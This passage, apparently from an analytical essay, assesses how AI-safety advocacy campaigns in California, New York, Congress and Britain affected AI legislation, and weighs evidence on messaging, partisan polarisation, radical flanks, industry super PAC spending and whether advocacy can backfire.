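Illinois has since adopted the missing audit requirement. Its July 2026 law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California has since created an official status for independent auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a November survey, Moses (2026) expected the state to adopt some form of emergency shutdown power "even without further intervention". If Moses is right, another campaign for that power would have little additional effect, even though the earlier one helped to put the idea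 on the agenda.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, with support from Encode and other safety groups. Like SB 1047, it combined disclosure requirements with a limit on which models developers could release. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

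New York Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December 2025, after the industry had lobbied against it for months. She first proposed replacing nearly all of the text with language from California's SB 53. The final agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature adopted the changes in 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

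Hochul's first offer shows roughly what she would have accepted without further bargaining, so comparing it with the final text helps show what the bargaining achieved. The sponsors and their supporters won a shorter deadline and an office to enforce it, but they could not save the one clause that would have made RAISE restrictive.

It is harder to establish why Hochul removed that clause. She may have been responding to the companies, which had begun to spend heavily on elections. She also said she wanted New York and California to share a single standard, which many businesses would welcome regardless of their views on AI safety. And President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill. Any of these reasons would explain a law much like California's, so we can't tell from the final text which mattered most.

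If nobody had campaigned for RAISE, New York might well have copied SB 53 a year or two later, which would have given it most of what it has now.

### The federal attempts to override state laws

The campaigners' clearest victory was over a proposal to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The proposal was a clause in a budget bill that the House passed by a single vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal money for broadband, so that it would comply with the chamber's budget rules.

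Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the clause. Child-safety groups opposed it because they feared losing state laws on chatbots and social media, and musicians and actors because they wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices and faces. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other groups that worry about frontier AI also lobbied against it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitation, was probably the decisive senator. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She withdrew from the deal the next day. Early on July 1, senators voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

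That margin overstates the opposition to the proposal. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he knew it had lost, and many of the other 98 had no strong objection to it. The vote on the whole budget bill later that day is more informative. The bill passed 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Losing one more Republican senator over a side issue would have defeated it, so a few determined opponents had unusual power.

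When Blackburn abandoned the deal, she said the clause could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She did not mention catastrophic AI, as she should have if fear of it had driven the result. The governors and attorneys general argued mainly for the states' right to protect their residents. This evidence favours the sceptics. Groups focused on frontier AI helped to enlarge the coalition, but the ten-year ban would probably have failed even without them.

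The frontier campaigners benefited from the victory more than they contributed to it. Blackburn's compromise would have protected some child-safety laws but left SB 53 and RAISE, neither yet signed, exposed to the ban. If Cruz had offered exemptions that satisfied child-safety groups and musicians, the frontier campaigners might have been almost alone in opposing the ban.

Supporters of an override seem to have learned from this. That autumn, House leaders tried and failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the task force's targets include California's, according to Moses. Congress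 had not passed an override by early December 2026.

### ControlAI's work in Britain

ControlAI took a slower approach in Britain. In late 2024 its staff began briefing legislators and asking them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They had briefed more than 70 by May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures had signed the group's statement, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

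ControlAI wrote the statement and asked for the signatures, so very few of these people would have signed such a text that year if nobody had asked them to. It is less clear how many changed their minds. Some had surely been worried already, and ControlAI may have approached sympathetic members first. Peers also risk little by signing, because they never face an election.

The campaign has not produced a law. The Labour government first promised its bill in July 2024, before most of these meetings took place, and has delayed it since, probably partly because ministers did not want to fall out with the Trump administration or discourage investment. A hundred legislators are fewer than one in ten of those eligible to sign, and most of them have no say in what the government introduces. The briefings may have persuaded some backbenchers and peers, but the delay shows that this was not enough.

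The campaign's claim to influence will be much stronger if ministers publish a bill containing a restriction that ControlAI asked for and ministers had not planned, and if members who signed the statement pressed for that restriction. A bill that only put existing safety tests into law would be little evidence of influence, because the government promised something like that before the campaign began.

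### Blocking, disclosure and real limits

The results fall into a pattern. (The last column is a judgment from the evidence above, not a measurement.)

| Campaign | What it sought | Result by December 2026 | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Audits, shutdown ability, limits on release | Vetoed | No such bill in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Law | A similar law, but later |
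| RAISE Act | Disclosure and limits on release | Law without the limits | Perhaps a copy of SB 53, later |
| Opposition to a federal override | No change to states' powers | No override passed | The 2025 ban probably still fails |
| ControlAI in Britain | Binding rules on the most powerful systems | Over 100 signatures, no law | Few signatures, no law |

Campaigners have helped block a law they opposed and pass two transparency laws. All three attempts to impose real limits have failed so far. Stopping a law was easier than passing a strict one, as it was for the Tea Party. The industry had the same advantage when the governor vetoed SB 1047, though he may have agreed with the industry without being persuaded by it.

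Three failures are not much evidence that real limits are unachievable. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. But the attempts were not independent, because the sponsors of RAISE could see what had happened to SB 1047, and Hochul could point to SB 53 as a ready-made alternative. A weak law in one state can evidently become the standard that companies and governors use to resist a stronger law in another.

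A transparency law can also become the basis for stricter rules. Illinois added audits to the California model within a year, and in December 2026 California's attorney general and a state senator proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Whether transparency laws lead to limits or replace them will depend partly on what happens to bills like that one. Until then, people can use the same record to argue that SB 53 is a step towards a pause or a substitute for one.

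### What the campaigns cost

Google and Meta spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying California officials on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, the Los Angeles Times reported. By comparison, PauseAI says it spent under $600,000 in its first three years. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in 2026 that PauseAI had only enough money to last until October.

Other groups are much richer. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, although it spends on many things besides lobbying. But Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California.

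Nobody knows how much the groups achieved, so we can't use these sums to work out their cost-effectiveness. Suppose the campaign for SB 53 cost $3 million, an invented figure. If it raised the chance of a law by September 2025 from 10% to 70%, each percentage point cost $50,000. If it raised the chance from 60% to 70%, each point cost $300,000. The documents connecting SB 1047 to SB 53 show that the campaign mattered, but we can't tell from them which starting point is right.

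The cost of the SB 53 campaign is also uncertain. The bill grew out of SB 1047, so the total should include at least part of what was spent on the earlier campaign. Wiener's staff worked on both bills at public expense, and volunteers and celebrities gave their time for free. The groups involved do not publish what they spent on each bill, and several were working on other laws at the same time.

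Campaigns also have no agreed unit for measuring influence. ControlAI could calculate a cost per signature from its British budget, and Encode could calculate a cost per law passed. But a signature on a statement and a 72-hour reporting deadline are both far from a pause, and nobody knows how much either one raises the chance of a pause. The calculation is even harder for PauseAI because it seeks an international treaty that no government has yet proposed. Its $600,000 might have slightly raised the chance of such a treaty or had no effect, and its protests, press coverage and meetings so far are consistent with both.

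## How advocacy can lower the odds

PauseAI's spending might also have made a treaty less likely. The argument that advocacy is either unnecessary or futile leaves out this possibility. A campaign backfires, on balance, when it is more likely to defeat a law (*b* in the four-case table) than to rescue one (*d*).

People sometimes claim both that campaigning is pointless and that it does harm, but the two claims are hard to reconcile. If a clumsy campaign can turn senators against a bill, senators are paying attention to campaigns, and a better one might win them over, although annoying a senator is easier than persuading one. The risk of backfire is a reason to want different advocacy, or less of it.

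### Which warnings move people

Advocacy fails most mildly when nobody responds to its message. This turns no one against a law, but the campaign loses whatever a better message would have achieved. Some people who share the campaigners' fears think that warnings about human extinction fail in this way.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18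 to 24.

This method ranks messages without showing how well any of them works. The ranking could look the same even if 80% of people would sign a petition after reading the worst message and 85% after reading the best. Everyone in the test saw a message, so it can't show whether the extinction messages put anyone off. Wording also mattered, since one line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which was neutral without it. The winning theme has a weakness too, because people in the focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

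Social Change Lab sought funding for a more demanding test with about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States, but the trial it published in March 2026 had 3,467 participants, all British adults. The researchers registered their plans in advance, randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, though that overall figure doesn't show which text persuaded them.

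The two studies agree about extinction but not about which message works best. Messages about jobs did best in the American study, while those about power stations and water did best in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the American study, didn't include an environmental theme, so their results can't show whether jobs would have beaten it.

Frightening messages did better in other experiments. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed stories about existential risk to some of their 10,800 American and British participants. The stories made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling story tested was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The story was hypothetical and set in the future, but it did better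 than stories taken from real news reports. Perhaps people respond poorly to warnings of extinction because the victims are eight billion strangers, and would respond better to a story about how a catastrophe affects one identifiable person.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer another explanation, citing terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. If this applied to AI, a warning about extinction could reduce support for a law. But 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce a classic finding of the theory in a project published in 2022. Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against this explanation.

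### From a survey answer to a law

Even a good message test may predict little about what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people to change an opinion, sign a real petition or give money to charity. The chatbots often changed both opinions and actions, but their effects on opinions had no detectable correlation with their effects on actions. Field trials avoid this problem by measuring behaviour directly. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial that researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion. They showed more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities advertisements for local climate events, some worded as urgent instructions and others as polite invitations, to see which drew more engagement. Campaigners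 would learn more from a similar trial of warnings about AI than from a ranking.

Anger's apparent value to a campaign also depends on what is measured. In Social Change Lab's trial, it was the only emotion that predicted action. But Stefan Leach and colleagues studied 1.2 million social media posts linking to nearly 25,000 petitions and found that outraged posts spread further without necessarily bringing in signatures, as Neuroscience News reports. A campaign that judges its posts by shares could easily choose ones that don't bring in signatures.

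Campaigning on a popular theme may lead to a different law from the one campaigners want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for wider measures against AI risk. In the 2025 fight over state AI laws, however, Sen. Blackburn's abandoned compromise would have protected some child-safety laws but not laws on frontier AI. Legislators can satisfy angry parents with a bill on chatbots. If that bill uses up the available time and goodwill, the campaign will have lowered the odds of a restriction on frontier AI.

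Broader grievances seem to draw more people to protests. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London alongside Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes a crowd of thousands. Da Rui and Fournes give 300 for PauseAI's largest protest, so the two figures may refer to different crowds. Arguments about extinction may still suit other audiences. ControlAI collected its signatures from British legislators by talking about the most extreme risks, and a legislator in a private briefing has more time to follow an argument than someone scrolling past an advertisement.

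### Losing people's trust

Campaigners who keep predicting disasters that do not happen may be ignored when one is close. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

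Unlike tornado warnings, which expire within the hour, most warnings about AI have no date. This protects campaigners from being clearly wrong, but it also makes their warnings easier to ignore. "AI 2027" is an exception, with a year in its title. Opponents have already declared other alarms false. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Within a year, officials in the same administration were alarmed by what Mythos could do.

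Polls conflict on whether public concern about AI has fallen, as it should have if years of warnings had worn out people's patience. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, a share that was holding steady in 2025. They also mention polls in which concern about harm from AI declined. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That could be fatigue, or people may have grown used to chatbots that did them no harm. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. These polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether concern recovered, but the earlier warnings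 evidently hadn't stopped Americans from being alarmed.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI, and argues that such campaigns lead to bad laws. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. Citing a large British study, evidently Social Change Lab's, he expects many messages about warfare and the environment. His example of the harm is nuclear power. He says oil companies spent years making people afraid of it, and that the reactors nobody built would have prevented millions of deaths from air pollution.

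Message testing isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who believes AI threatens both jobs and human survival can truthfully talk about jobs to people who worry about them. The objection is stronger against a group that cares only about extinction but campaigns on water use because that message tested well, particularly if the group knows the claim is exaggerated. Ng's nuclear example is also weaker evidence than he suggests, since costs and weak demand helped hold reactors back. To the extent that he is right about it, the frightening campaign succeeded. He mainly objects that such campaigns produce harmful laws, not that they make laws less likely.

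Ng's article illustrates one way advocacy could lower the odds of restrictive AI policy. Social Change Lab published its results for campaigners to use, and Ng used them to warn his readers against the campaigners. Voters who learn that a group chose its message from a ranked list may reasonably trust it less.

### When one party owns the cause

A campaign can gain supporters and still reduce a bill's chances if it gains them all in one party. Suppose that a Senate has 50 members from each party, and that a bill on frontier AI needs 60 votes. At first 28 members of each party support it, or 56 in all. Then one party adopts the cause as its own. Its support rises to 48, and the other party's falls to eight. The total is still 56, but the bill's sponsors now have only two unpersuaded members left on their own side, and must find the rest among 42 opponents for whom a yes vote has become disloyal.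 (The numbers are invented.)

Climate change followed roughly this pattern in the United States. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun. A decade later, they were more than 30 percentage points apart. Campaigners weren't the only cause, since fossil fuel companies and party leaders worked hard to create the division, but campaigners couldn't prevent it.

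AI has not split the public in this way so far. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and described AI as not yet strongly polarising. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans' support for regulation depended mostly on whether they thought existing policy went far enough, and less on partisan cues.

Politicians are already dividing by party over AI restrictions. Of the four most restrictive bills in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. The best-known advocate of a ban is Bernie Sanders, whose support could make some Republicans less willing to consider one. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, promised to help candidates of both parties, but in Texas it had spent money only on Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

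*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, an insider's critique, concluded that it was already too late. The essay argued that the officials who then mattered had either convinced themselves they knew how to make AI safe or decided that AI safety was about "wokeness", and would not change their minds. It was too pessimistic about the Trump administration, which changed course considerably in 2026, though because of a new AI model rather than better messaging.

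Campaigners can limit partisan sorting. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* tested 17 ways of getting 31,324 Americans to support action on climate change publicly, politically or financially. The most consistently effective one, which emphasized what people can achieve together and how good it feels, raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. Appeals to purity and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do, also worked, including among Republicans. If these appeals can work for climate change after decades of division, they should work more easily for AI.

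### Radical allies

Sociologists call the more extreme members of a movement its radical flank, and disagree about whether they help the moderates or discredit them. Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate civil rights organisations received much more money from outside donors in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent. He thought the radicals had made the moderates attractive to donors who wanted calm, but donors were reacting to many other events in those years.

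Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an animal rights or climate movement with a moderate faction and a second faction, and the researchers varied whether the second faction's tactics or agenda were radical. People supported the moderates more when the second faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

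PauseAI makes radical demands using conventional tactics, a combination that did not help moderates in the experiments. Its supporters often argue that demanding a pause makes licensing look moderate. Two experiments can't rule that effect out, but the argument has less support than people who repeat it seem to think.

Evidence from real protests comes from Britain. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists blocked London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial of news coverage. The researchers picked 100 articles about disruptive protests, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573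 people who had just read one with 649 who had not. Those who had read an article were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. People can dislike a protest and still think about its subject, but neither study measured whether a law became more likely.

AI advocacy also has a radical flank. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, a small American group, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office. In the spring of 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomer" rhetoric, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026). Riots can lose a cause votes, as they probably did in 1968, and opponents can link campaigners to an attack without evidence that the campaigners approved of it. But ten House members still asked for AI legislation that September, and new bills appeared afterwards.

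### The industry organises

Campaigners can also lower their own chances by giving a rich opponent a reason to fight. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described its targets as tougher AI laws and "the lawmakers behind them". Public First formed some months later to counter the network (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

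| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |
| Spending by late June, with similar groups | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

In the primaries, the groups that wanted regulation outspent those that did not, but they lost the race they cared about most. Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher in June. The industry spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if that money decided the race, the winner was still a supporter of regulation. The figures for New York come from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,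 and the totals come from Fortune (2026).

The industry did worse in November. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

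Earlier counts had made the industry look much stronger. After the New York primary, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. A network can build such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

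The money may even have helped its targets. Industry groups had "made the technology a more visible issue for voters", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that Bores said the spending had raised the issue, though as a losing candidate he had reason to look for some benefit. But in July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

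Election results also don't show whether the money achieves its main purpose, which is to deter legislators. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage comes from legislators' fear of them. If a state senator drops an AI bill to avoid an expensive primary, no committee's win rate changes. Governor Hochul removed the release limits from RAISE four months after Leading the Future began, and the committee's existence may have been one of her reasons. Meta could frighten legislators without spending much, since *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists two of its committees as dormant with $65 million between them.

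Leading the Future appeared eight weeks after senators voted 99–1 against overriding state AI laws, and about ten weeks after New York's legislature passed RAISE. That timing is consistent with a reaction to campaigners. Nobody would have spent $8.1 million against Bores over AI if he had not sponsored a bill on it. But *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) traces the strategy to Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies built without a movement like PauseAI protesting against them. The AI industry also had reason to resist the many state bills about chatbots, hiring or faked images. AI companies with billions at stake would probably have set up a political fund even without campaigners, who had more influence on whom it attacked than on whether it existed.

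A federal override of state laws would be a more damaging reaction. Ng supports one partly because he thinks a single state's law could stifle development everywhere. If Congress passed an override in response to the California and New York laws, the campaigns for those laws would have helped to remove both the laws and the states' power to write stricter ones. Supporters of an override have failed several times, but a single success would have this effect.

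### The case against calling for a pause

Some people who want strict rules still think that calling for a pause does more harm than good. They argue that a legislator has limited goodwill and attention, and that campaigners waste them on a demand she can't meet when she might have agreed to audits. The demand also goes beyond what most people want. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% thought AI should be regulated.

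Majority support for a pause gives little reason to think that calls for one repel people, and Kingdon thought that bills with no chance of passing could make officials more receptive to better bills they would later pass. The record in Congress also doesn't suggest that calls for a pause have exhausted anyone's patience, since the main bills have become stricter after three years of them. Mythos and the July break-in explain much of that change, so the calls may still have done some harm that these larger events concealed.

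The second worry is that campaigners will succeed too early, or with a bad law. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would deprive safety researchers of the advanced models they need to study and push development towards less careful countries. She also argued that developers could use chips accumulated during the pause to make a sudden leap when it ended. Supporters of a pause reply that an international agreement would prevent much of this, and that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

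Belrose uses "backfire" to mean that the policy would make the world more dangerous, not that campaigning would make the policy less likely. Her argument is compatible with PauseAI succeeding. It implies lower odds of restriction only if a bad law discredits the idea. For example, a six-month pause that ended with no visible benefit and a Chinese company in the lead would be easy to repeal and very hard to pass again. In that case, campaigners would have made a restriction more likely in 2027 but less likely in 2030.

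Hostile campaigns might also alienate developers, whose cooperation any workable rule needs. Engineers who hear protesters call them murderers may stop listening to colleagues who worry about safety. This is plausible for individuals, but there is little sign of it overall. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* after years of demonstrations outside their offices. Perhaps more would have signed without the protests, but nobody has shown this.

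The most troubling objection is that warnings about AI have made people want to build it. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that it will be extremely powerful, and investors and generals may remember only that part. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but he probably didn't make it up. Vice President Vance likewise came away from "AI 2027" concerned mainly about an arms race.

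Joep Meindertsma and others reply that this damage has already been done. When only a few hundred people took AGI seriously, a persuasive warning could prompt someone to start an AI company. Now companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and governments already know it matters, so they would learn very little from another warning. This reply is more convincing about investors than about defence ministries. If a briefing convinced a government that superintelligence was two years away, but not that it was uncontrollable, the government could still start a military programme that made a treaty harder to negotiate.

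### Harmful or merely small

Many kinds of advocacy are unlikely to lower the odds of restrictive policy, though how much they raise them is uncertain. Letters from constituents, polite briefings and published lists of supporters seldom give anyone a reason to oppose a bill they would otherwise have backed. In the experiments on legislators, effects ranged from substantial to roughly zero. A message about extinction that leaves most readers unmoved also belongs in this group, because the experiments suggest that it is weak rather than off-putting.

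A campaign could either raise or lower the odds of restrictive policy when it can change who is on each side. Large election spending can do this, and so can a ban that only one party's politicians will sponsor. So can a strict state law if Congress is close to overriding state laws, or a warning if it reaches officials who are more likely to race than to negotiate. In these cases *b* may be nearly as large as *d* or larger, and even a good estimate of how much attention a campaign attracted won't show whether it raised or lowered the odds.

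Uncertainty about whether a campaign will raise or lower a law's chances isn't a sufficient reason to do nothing. Suppose a campaign has a 70% chance of adding two percentage points to the law's probability of passing and a 30% chance of subtracting three. On average, it adds half a point. If its organisers could find out beforehand whether it would backfire, and cancel it if so, the average gain would rise to 1.4 points. So a group planning to spend $15 million on a candidate should probably use some of that money first to find out how the other party's legislators would react.

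Most of these risks are lower for small groups, because no party will change its position on AI over 300 marchers and no investor will start a super PAC to oppose them. Small groups can still waste their members' time. Their greatest risk is probably a supporter who turns violent, since opponents can use one person's violence to discredit the whole movement.
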